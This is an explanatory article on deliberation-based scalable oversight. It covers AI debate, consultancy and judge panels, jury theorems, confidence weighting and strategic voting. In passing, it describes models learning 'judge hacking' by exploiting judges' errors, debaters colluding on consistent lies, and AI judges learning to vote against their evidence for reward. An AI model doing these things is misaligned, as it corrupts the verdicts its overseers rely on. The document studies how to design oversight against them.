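# Deliberation-based oversight protocols for AI judges and debaters

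## What is a deliberation-based oversight protocol?

A deliberation-based oversight protocol is a procedure for judging an AI system's work. Several participants exchange reasons, and may change their answers, before anyone gives a final ruling. The participants can be people, AI systems or both. These protocols are a form of scalable oversight, which refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems.

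These protocols are needed because AI systems can do work that their overseers cannot check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human overseer can manage. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and a machine can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done correctly. For example, someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it succeeded. In the hardest tasks, the overseer can neither do the work nor spot what is wrong with it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it how it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that even an expert would find the full output of an autonomous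 AI agent very difficult to judge directly.

Someone still needs a verdict, a final answer about whether the work is right. A person deciding whether to rely on a model uses the verdict to accept or reject the model's answer. In training, developers turn the verdict into a reward that makes the model more likely to produce similar work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses debate this way. Wrongly accepting an answer lets one faulty piece of work through, while wrongly rewarding one teaches the model to repeat the fault. After enough wrong rewards, the model may learn to win by exploiting its judges' mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

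### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. The systems that argue are the debaters, and they have no say in the verdict. Irving and colleagues described the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
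4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The judge might be told to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, whereas experimenters often assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. After training, the model can simply state its answer without a debate.

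The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debate follows a single line of disagreement down to something the judge can check, rather than covering every argument on a question. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about twenty such halvings, only one number is in dispute, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

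Irving and colleagues made the hope precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can settle the questions it can compute itself (the complexity class P). If one AI system can supply a supporting argument *x*, the answer is yes when some argument passes *H*'s check, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) (the class NP). If an opponent can then reply with *y*, the answer is yes when some argument passes whatever the opponent replies, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

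Irving and colleagues stressed that this result is an analogy, since no trained model plays perfectly and no person is an error-free algorithm. In their only experiment, which was small, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. The two figures are not fully comparable, because in the debate the judge chose between two named digits instead of ten, although the liar also got credit if any one of the nine false digits succeeded.

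In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which credits the baseline to Michael and colleagues (2023), points out that ordinary use of a model has the same structure, because a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Debate can also include questions from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also ran an interactive debate, in which the judge could question both debaters after each round.

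### A panel at work: the bridge calculation

A panel is several judges who rule on the same question. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among participants who may change their answers before the verdict. Expert input is testimony, briefings or answers from specialists who inform the panel but do not vote. Papers on debate often call the debaters "experts", but that is a different role because a debater has a side to defend.

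Suppose an AI system designs a road bridge and submits several hundred pages of load calculations, according to which both main girders are strong enough. A teacher, a baker and a retired postman, none of whom knows any engineering, must decide whether the calculations are right.

Debater A defends the calculation, and Debater B attacks one line of it. Each girder can withstand a bending load of 2,800 kilonewton-metres. The calculation puts the load on each girder at 2,500, with 1,500 from the bridge's own weight and 1,000 from the heaviest permitted lorry. B argues that the figure of 1,000 assumes the girders share the lorry's weight equally, while the drawings show the traffic lane close to one girder, which must then take three quarters of that weight. A replies that the thick concrete deck evens out the load.

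The judges cannot tell which of these is good engineering, so they ask an engineer. She has not checked the several hundred pages and does not say who should win. She tells them that a stiff deck can spread weight across a long row of beams, but with only two girders, the one nearer the weight carries more of it, as when two people carry a plank with a heavy box near one end.

Each judge now privately writes down an answer and a confidence out of 100. The teacher puts "right" at 35, the baker "right" at 40 and the postman "wrong" at 80. A simple majority vote would pass the calculation, two to one. A confidence-weighted vote, which counts each answer in proportion to the confidence its judge reports, would fail it, 80 to 75.

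Then they confer. The teacher had accepted the point about the plank but assumed the girder was more than strong enough. The postman works through the numbers. If half the lorry is 1,000, three quarters is 1,500, and adding 1,500 for the bridge itself gives 3,000, which is more than 2,800. The teacher changes to "wrong". The baker finds it hard to believe that such a thorough document contains such a simple mistake, and doesn't change votes. The panel had agreed beforehand to decide by majority, so the verdict is "wrong", two to one. The client sends the calculation back. In a training run, the system that wrote it would get a low reward.

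Letting the engineer decide would probably work just as well in this case. The case for a panel is stronger when a question draws on more specialisms than any one person has, when specialists disagree, or when the available specialist has an interest in the outcome. The example is also an easy one, because the dispute came down to a plank and an addition. Irving and colleagues worried about arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot grasp, and a real dispute may not reduce to something a postman can work out on paper.

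### The choices that define a protocol

Changing any one row of the table below gives a different protocol, and possibly a different verdict on the same evidence.

| Choice | Common options | The bridge panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | One AI system (consultancy); two with opposing answers (debate) | Two AI debaters |
| Who judges | One judge or several; people, AI systems or both | Three non-specialists |
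| Who advises | Nobody; specialists who testify, brief the panel or answer questions | One engineer, without a vote |
| Whether judges confer | Separate answers only; discussion before the final answer | Discussion after a private ballot |
| Whether they must agree | Disagreement may stand; discussion must end in consensus | Disagreement may stand |
| How answers combine | Majority; confidence-weighted vote; consensus | Majority |
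| What the verdict is for | Accepting the work; rewarding a model in training | Either |

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared many of these combinations in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their human groups had two to four judges and a neutral coordinator, who opened the session, encouraged people to speak and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Their AI panels had three or seven judges, odd numbers to avoid ties. In the deliberating panels, each AI judge set out its main points, replied to the others in a second round, and gave a final verdict in a third after reading the whole exchange. Only some of these panels had to reach consensus. Other panels voted without deliberating.

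When judges vote is also a design choice. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before the debate, after the debate and again after the group stage, so they could tell which step had changed people's minds. Collecting answers only at the end doesn't show whether the arguments convinced a judge or the judge gave way to the majority. If the baker had switched because the other two had, the vote would have been three to nil with no more evidence behind it.

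### Who deliberates

The bridge panel is an example of people deliberating with expert input. The closest familiar institution is the jury. Irving and colleagues made the same comparison, noting that in court, specialists explain details to jurors who have no knowledge of the field.

AI judges can also deliberate. Three language models can replace the human judges while the rest of the procedure stays the same. This is useful because training requires far more verdicts than people have time to give. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by AI judges. The 2018 proposal addressed the same shortage by training a model to predict human judges' verdicts and having it judge most debates in their place. Being able to produce more verdicts does not show that AI judges who deliberate make good decisions.

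Deliberation among the debaters changes the procedure more. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) borrows from mediation. A third party helps the disputing AI systems reach agreement instead of picking a winner. The reasoning is that a weak judge will find it increasingly hard to understand and evaluate everything that stronger systems claim. In the bridge case, a mediator might ask A and B to agree first on where the lane runs, then on how two girders share a weight, until one of them gave up its position. Their agreement would then be the answer, so the method relies heavily on the two not making the same mistake.

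In some protocols, the same models serve as both panel members and advocates. In one that Carro and colleagues ran, a person deliberated with two language models, each instructed to argue for one of the two answers.

### From one judge to a group

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, no reply would change the judge's mind. They suggested possible fixes, including taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges and giving extra weight to people who proved better at judging, but they did not discuss having judges talk to one another.

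That idea appears a year later in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper argued that whether debate works depends heavily on human psychology, and that researchers could study debate without waiting for better AI by having people play every role. One of its seven questions was whether teams make better judges than individuals. Irving and Askell wrote that a majority vote was the simplest option, but that "several people talking through an answer together" might be stronger.

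They also reported informal debates on theoretical computer science, with specialists as debaters and laypeople as judges. In the first, even the layperson who sat in on the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a fair argument for letting a panel ask questions.

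In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team still listed the design of human adjudication as an open problem. That August, The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, invited applications for funding to work on it. The cognitive science agenda behind the call assumes that a model knows more than its human raters, and that the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle even if nobody can see it immediately. The question is then how to arrange the raters so that the model still learns to produce good outputs. Possible approaches include weighting ratings by confidence, pooling several people's answers, letting raters discuss before they rate, and letting them question the model. The fund has since grown to £27 million and backed 60 projects across alignment research, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

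### Stakes, identity and persuasion

People who deliberate usually do so under conditions that nobody had to design. They live with the result, they will meet again, and a good argument can sometimes change their minds. AI systems do not come with these conditions. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, observes that AI systems operate without the constraint of social norms and institutions. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper with several of the same authors, notes that people in an exchange are accountable to each other. The 2018 proposal gives reasons to doubt that a protocol for AI judges and debaters must recreate all of these conditions, so it is better to ask whether the protocol needs each one.

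It is unclear whether participants need shared stakes, meaning that they gain or lose together depending on whether the verdict is right. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided against it because, without an independent test of honesty, the two could collude on a consistent pair of lies. Their design relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other. This argument doesn't address how to reward judges on a panel.

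Participants may have a persistent identity, so that others can recognise them over time and treat them according to their past conduct. Whether this helps may well depend on whether the game is strictly competitive. In the 2018 game, each debate stands alone and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so memory of earlier rounds does not change the best way to play. Irving and colleagues also sketched a version with new debaters at every step, so that no one would have a motive to defend an earlier speaker's lie.

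The last question is how readily a judge should change an answer when someone offers reasons, good or bad. Irving and Askell thought that debate would amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who adjusts once someone points out the bias could still produce fair debates, while a judge who welcomes every argument for what he or she already thinks could end up further from the truth. But Irving and colleagues wrote that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. A protocol has to get judges to change their answers when the case requires it, as the teacher did, and to hold firm when it doesn't, as the baker did.

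## When should a panel be more accurate than one judge?

The oldest argument for a panel is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, that a group settles by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake is no evidence that another has made it too. Under those assumptions a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the panel grows. (Panels here have odd numbers, to avoid ties.)

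If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three are, which has probability *p*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At 60% each, that is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. In general, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* judges are right is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. The majority's accuracy is the sum of these chances for every *k* above *n*/2. For seven judges at 60%, it is 71.0%.

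To see why more judges help, add two to a panel of 2*m* − 1. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the old panel split *m* to *m* − 1 and both of them side with the minority. Sometimes this rescues a wrong verdict and sometimes it spoils a right one. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiling is

C(2*m* − 1, *m*) × *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ᵐ × (2*p* − 1),

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. At 60%, going from one judge to three adds 4.8 percentage points, from three to five 3.5, and from five to seven 2.8. The gains shrink but never stop, and 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time. The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large panel, the share of judges who are right settles close to *p*, and if *p* is above one half, that share is a majority.

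If *p* is below one half, the last factor in the formula is negative, so each extra pair of judges makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority verdict of three judges is right 35.2% of the time, and that of seven is right 29.0% of the time.

The case for a panel depends on whether its judges are more likely than not to be right, and nobody can assume that in scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues feared that a judge might already believe the falsehood a debater opens with. Such a judge is much more likely to be wrong than right on that question, and adding six judges with the same belief would make the wrong verdict close to certain.

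### Errors that judges share

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call it "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't ensure it. Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because the same witnesses, concepts and methods, or even something as irrelevant as a hot room, can influence all their votes. All three judges on the bridge panel heard the same engineer, so if her comparison with the plank had been misleading, it would have misled all of them.

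A panel gains less accuracy when its judges don't always judge independently. Suppose the seven judges share a single judgment in half of cases, with 60% accuracy, and judge independently in the rest. The panel's accuracy is then halfway between 60% and the 71.0% it would reach with fully independent judges, or about 65.5%. Adding more judges can't raise it above 80%.

That is a fairly mild kind of dependence. The encyclopedia also describes a classic model in which one member is an opinion leader whom each of the others copies with some probability. If the leader is right 60% of the time, and each of the other six judges copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the majority is right only 61.8% of the time. That is the best such a panel can do at any size, and with more than seven judges its accuracy falls back towards 60%. In a very large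 panel, the copied votes always make the majority agree with the leader, so the panel is exactly as accurate as its leader.

One way to repair the theorem is to hold fixed whatever influences all the judges, such as the evidence they share. Their remaining errors may well then be independent. But *p* must now be above one half for each possible body of evidence, and this condition may fail when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia describes this as a dilemma, because holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that judges are usually right in every resulting class of cases.

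Dietrich and Spiekermann make a weaker assumption, that judges' accuracy lies a given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below. Larger panels are still more accurate under this assumption, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. It approaches the share of questions on which the evidence points to the right answer, plus half the share on which it points to neither answer. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, and 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Each judge is then right 60% of the time on average. A panel of seven is right 68.7% of the time, and no panel of any size exceeds 75%. On the misleading questions, the panel of seven is right 12.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge.

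When a panel judges an AI debate, the evidence its members share is mostly the transcript. If the honest debater argues so badly that most readers would reach the wrong answer, adding more readers makes the panel less accurate.

Even the weaker assumption can fail when judges lean towards one answer. Judges who tend to accept what they are shown might recognise sound work 90% of the time and faulty work only 30% of the time. If half the work is faulty, each judge is right 60% of the time on average, the same as before. A majority vote of seven such judges is right only 56.2% of the time. The panel hardly ever rejects sound work, but it passes 87% of the faulty work, compared with 70% for a single judge. An average accuracy above one half is therefore poor evidence that a panel will help. Whoever sets up the panel should find out how often the judges are right on faulty work.

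The table works out each case for panels of different sizes. In every row, a single judge is right 60% of the time.

| How the judges err | Three judges | Seven judges | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64.8% | 71.0% | Near 100% |
| All share one judgment half the time | 62.4% | 65.5% | 80% |
| Each copies one leader half the time | 61.2% | 61.8% | 60% |
| Right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 64.2% | 68.7% | 75% |
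| Right 90% of the time on sound work, 30% on faulty work | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50% |

These judges are invented. Finding out which row real AI judges resemble requires measurement, which a later section discusses. The first row is the only one that suggests a big enough panel can make up for mediocre judges.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Judges also differ in ability, so a panel can be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 80% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 74.4% of the time.

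Unequal weights can fix this, and it is possible to work out the best ones. Assume the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, that errors are independent, and that each judge is as good at spotting one answer as the other. When a judge who is right with probability *p* says that the work is faulty, that vote is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the work is faulty as if it is sound. This ratio is the judge's odds of being right. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. So each vote should count for

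*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the panel should choose the answer with the larger total.

If each vote is weighted by the natural log of the judge's odds of being right, a judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Two 60% judges can't outvote the 80% judge, but four can, by 1.62 to 1.39. If weights were proportional to accuracy, two 60% judges would wrongly outvote the 80% judge. A judge at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a judge below 50% gets a negative weight, so the panel should count that judge's vote for the other side.

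Even ideal weighting doesn't always make a panel much more accurate than its best judge. With one judge at 80% accuracy and four at 60%, the ideal weights give 80.5%. A plain majority vote of the same five would give 75.2%, so the weights at least keep the weaker judges from pulling the panel's accuracy below the best judge's.

Nobody knows the judges' true accuracy on a new question, so a confidence-weighted vote uses the confidence they report. On the bridge panel, the postman answered "wrong" with a confidence of 80, while the teacher and the baker answered "right" with 35 and 40. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, the postman is claiming a 90% chance of being correct, the teacher 67.5% and the baker 70%. The formula gives them weights of 2.20, 0.73 and 0.85. "Wrong" wins by 2.20 to 1.58, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the calculation is wrong.

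Weighting votes by confidence fails if confidence does not track accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, but one always claims 95%. That judge's log-odds weight is 2.94, while the other two, who report 60%, have a combined weight of 0.81, so the overconfident judge decides every verdict. The panel's accuracy drops from 64.8% to 60%. If the overconfident judge is right only 40% of the time, so is the panel, whereas a plain majority of the same three would be right 55.2% of the time.

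The formula can give the wrong confidence even when judges are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right, if their errors are not independent. Suppose two judges are each 80% sure, and both are sure only because of what the same engineer told them. Adding their weights gives 94% confidence, although the panel has counted one 80% source twice. The ballots alone don't show that the judges shared a source.

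### What discussion can add and take away

Discussion lets judges combine the reasons behind their conclusions instead of only counting the conclusions, as a vote does. For example, the postman's sum changed the teacher's mind about the bridge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a sharing of sources. If the discussion goes well, each judge's vote comes to depend on the evidence and ideas of the whole panel, not just that judge's own. Having more to draw on tends to make each judge more accurate, but drawing on the same material makes the judges' errors more alike. The entry illustrates the possible benefit with a hypothetical example, which it calls extreme, of a group whose members go from 40% accuracy to 80%. If their errors stayed independent, the accuracy of a panel of seven would rise from 29.0% to 96.7%.

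If discussion makes judges more likely to share the same errors, it has to raise their individual accuracy enough to make up for the lost independence. Seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 71.0% of the time. If discussion makes them share a single judgment half the time, their individual accuracy has to rise to about 64% for the panel to break even. If they always end up agreeing completely, the panel is only as accurate as their shared view, which has to be right more than 71.0% of the time for the panel to improve. A discussion that raised every judge from 60% to 68% and produced complete agreement would therefore lower the panel's accuracy from 71.0% to 68%.

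This seems to me the most useful way to read a unanimous panel.

If judges reach the same verdict separately, their agreement is strong evidence that it is correct, because several of them would have had to make the same mistake for it to be wrong. When they deliberate first, the evidence from their agreement is about as strong as the best argument anyone put forward.

The encyclopedia conjectures that deliberation usually improves judgments, but acknowledges that groups sometimes pass misleading evidence around, follow a bad leader, or fall into a cascade in which each member defers to earlier speakers. The likely benefit also depends on who is on the panel, because members who already know the same things and reason the same way have little to tell each other. Copies of one language model that have all read the same transcript should therefore gain less from conferring than a teacher, a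 baker and a postman would, although this is an inference from the theory.

Panel size can affect how accurate each judge is, but Condorcet's theorem assumes a judge is equally accurate in a group of three and a group of 333. Large groups can be too unwieldy for a good discussion, and their members may feel less responsible and make less effort. So the best size for a deliberating panel may be finite, even if all its judges are competent.

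### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations so far assume that judges vote for the answer they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that jurors who all want the right verdict can have a reason to vote against what they believe.

In a simple example, three jurors judge a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points to the correct verdict 70% of the time. They vote without talking, and conviction requires all three votes. They consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so each wants a conviction if guilt is more likely than innocence.

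Suppose one juror's evidence points to innocence. If either of the other two votes to acquit, the defendant goes free however she votes. Her vote matters only when both of the others vote to convict, and if they are voting on their evidence, both must have seen signs of guilt. Two pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if he is innocent. The probability of guilt in that case is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, so she votes to convict even though her own evidence points to innocence.

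The jurors can't all do this every time, because their votes to convict would then give no information about what they had seen. In the stable outcome, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, a juror who sees evidence of innocence votes to convict about 31% of the time with these numbers. The jury convicts 14.1% of innocent defendants, compared with 2.7% if everyone had voted honestly, and still acquits half of the guilty. With twelve jurors, it convicts 20.7% of the innocent. This fits Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general finding that a larger jury under a unanimity rule may convict more innocent people.

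In this example, majority rule removes the temptation to vote against one's own evidence. A juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their evidence then cancels out, so her own should decide. Honest majority voting is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for strategic voting under unanimity. The temptation also disappears under unanimity if jurors convict only when they are more than 70% sure.

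Some people do vote this way in laboratory experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a similar problem and reports that, under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The group verdicts matched the theory less well than the individual votes did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many voters may be unable or unwilling to calculate this way, and that even a slight wish to vote sincerely can outweigh the calculation in a large group, where one vote rarely decides the outcome.

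The jurors in this model all want the same verdict for the same reasons, and they gain or lose together. Shared stakes are therefore not enough to make a panel's votes honest, at least when its members cannot talk to each other.

### Talking before the vote

Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that real jurors do talk. He added a non-binding straw poll, whose totals the jurors see before they vote. If the juror with evidence of innocence reports it honestly and the other two report guilt, all three know that the evidence is two to one for guilt and that guilt is 70% likely. They all vote to convict, which is what she wants too. She has no reason to hide her evidence, because the others use it as she would. The unanimous jury is then as accurate as the honest majority, at 78.4%. Coughlan also found that honest voting can be stable when a split jury leads to a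 mistrial instead of an acquittal.

The argument assumes that jurors would agree once they had seen all the evidence. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) examines what happens when they would not. In its example, two cautious jurors will convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while the third will convict if even one does. Suppose everyone knows these preferences, the voting rule is unanimity, and the third juror has seen evidence of innocence. Her report can change the verdict only if both cautious jurors have seen evidence of guilt. In that case she wants a conviction, and they will agree only if she also reports evidence of guilt, so she lies. Coughlan had shown that when jurors' preferences are known to differ in this way, no voting rule can guarantee full honesty.

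Uncertainty about the other jurors can help, which is not what one would expect. Suppose nobody knows who is cautious, and the majority decides. The less cautious juror with evidence of innocence now runs a risk if she lies. She might persuade two cautious jurors to convict, which she would welcome if both had seen guilt. But if the other two are like her and both saw innocence, her lie would convict someone whom all three would have acquitted. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that honesty is her best policy when

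((1 − *q*)/*q*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*)/((1 − *p*)³ + *p*³),

where *q* is the chance that any other juror is cautious and *p* is how often the evidence points the right way. A cautious juror who has seen evidence of guilt faces the mirror image of this condition. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, both kinds of juror are honest if *q* is between about 43% and 57%. With 90% evidence the range widens to between 26% and 74%. Better evidence makes it more likely that the others have seen what she has seen, so a lie is more likely to backfire.

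This protection disappears under unanimity. Each juror can veto a conviction, so if her lie pushes the others too far toward convicting, she can still vote to acquit. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that all members would always agree on how much evidence a conviction needs. A group that meets this condition can be honest under any voting rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen also conclude that asking members to declare their biases before a discussion works against full disclosure.

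These results apply to claims that nobody can check. When jurors can produce verifiable evidence, the ranking can reverse, and they can reveal more information under unanimity than under other rules. This matters for debate panels because a judge can often point to a line in the transcript for the others to read, though an impression that an argument is weak is much harder to verify.

### What an AI judge's preferences might be

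The jurors in these models are idealised people, and applying the results to AI judges is an inference. A juror's preference in the models is how sure he or she must be before voting to convict. The closest equivalent in an AI judge is how much doubt it takes for it to reject a piece of work, which depends on its instructions and training. A judge told to reject anything it can't verify and one told to reject only definite faults would differ in much the same way as Austen-Smith and Feddersen's jurors.

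Copies of one model with the same instructions probably have similar thresholds, which favours honest discussion, but they are also likely to make similar mistakes. Varying the models or the instructions may make both the mistakes and the thresholds less alike. Ideally, the judges on a panel would notice different things but apply the same standard.

Preferences could also mean whatever training rewards. If a developer rewards every judge when the panel's verdict is right, the judges have shared stakes, and each gains by passing on what it has noticed. But if the judges vote without conferring, and the panel rejects work only when all of them find it faulty, the same reward reproduces Feddersen and Pesendorfer's problem. A judge could learn the strategy without reasoning its way to it, because training favours whatever earns more reward. Rewarding each judge for the accuracy of its own answer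 would remove that incentive, but a judge would then gain nothing by helping the others, and helping would reduce its reward if the reward depended on outperforming them. A developer could combine the two by scoring each judge's private ballot on its own accuracy, and its contributions to the discussion on whether the panel's final verdict is right.

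## What do small groups of people gain from discussion and expert input?

Experiments on people can test whether discussion improves accuracy enough to make up for the loss of independence. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested 5,180 people in the audience of a public event in Buenos Aires. Each person first wrote private answers to eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, while a sixth person recorded the result without taking part. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private.

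The main comparisons use the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete records. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Individuals' own answers also had 31% less error on average after the discussion. Having a second try explains little of this, because on questions that nobody had discussed, the average of the second answers was less than 3% more accurate than the average of the first.

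The result for a single group, which matters more for designing a panel, is less impressive. One group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the plain average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out. Carro and colleagues cite this experiment in support of using small panels to judge AI debates, but it is better evidence for using several separate panels than for using one.

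When answers are either right or wrong, a majority vote across panels could serve a similar purpose to averaging, provided that each panel is right more often than not and the panels' errors are independent. With fifteen people, it may therefore be better to form three panels of five than one panel of fifteen.

### What people do when they talk

To study how the groups had reached their answers, Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven mechanical rules, including taking the median, weighting by confidence and following the most confident member. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the main way they had reached agreement, at 7.7 out of 10. They rated following whoever was least willing to budge between 2 and 3.5. However, people's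 accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence, and nobody had recorded the conversations.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded the conversations of 500 people in text chatrooms, in groups of four with up to five minutes per question. Raters scored each conversation for two strategies. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. One strategy is to pool the guesses, perhaps by dropping the extremes and averaging the rest. The other is to set the guesses aside and work out a new answer, reasoning that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys at 3.5 metres each. Groups that used more of the second strategy tended to make smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20).

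To test whether the strategy caused the improvement, a second experiment randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the problem into parts or to combine their first estimates. The groups that broke it into parts were more accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a third experiment, people who used the strategy in a group improved more than people who used it alone, so the benefit didn't come only from knowing the strategy.

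In the chatrooms, unlike in the Buenos Aires auditorium, a single group's agreed answer was clearly better than the average of its members' first answers. The extra time may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in group size and in whether people spoke or typed. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to questions with categorical answers, and a panel's verdict is usually categorical.

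### Seeing other people's answers without their reasons

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They seated 144 students in Zurich in isolated cubicles, in sessions of twelve, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the question, the students saw no answers, the average of the twelve answers, or all twelve.

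When students saw the others' answers, their own answers moved much closer together. The students also became more confident, although the error of the group's combined answer did not fall significantly. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The twelve final estimates would therefore have given an observer a worse guide to the truth than the more scattered original ones.

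None of these students could explain their own number or challenge anyone else's. The experiment is therefore good evidence against showing judges a running tally of votes, but much weaker evidence against letting them talk to each other.

But sharing numerical estimates can also help, even among people with the same political bias. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) put Republicans and Democrats into separate groups and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants saw answers from others in their own party and could revise theirs. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together without any contact between them. Becker cautioned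 that the participants were motivated to be accurate, so the result may not carry over to people who would rather win an argument or stir up controversy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 35% is a gain for individuals, while Lorenz and colleagues were mainly concerned with the group's combined answer. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show how the two are related. If error means the squared distance from the truth, then

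change in average individual error = change in the group average's error + change in the variance of the answers.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, while the average individual squared error is 1,500. After talking, they say 110, 120 and 130. The group's average is now 120, which raises its squared error to 400, but the average individual squared error has fallen to 467. The members are more accurate on average because they gave up their extreme guesses, but their combined answer is worse.

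Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. Answers moved closer together in 90% of the trials, and in every one of those, individual accuracy improved more, or worsened less, than the accuracy of the group's average answer. A panel gives only one verdict, so evidence that its members became more accurate doesn't show that the verdict did.

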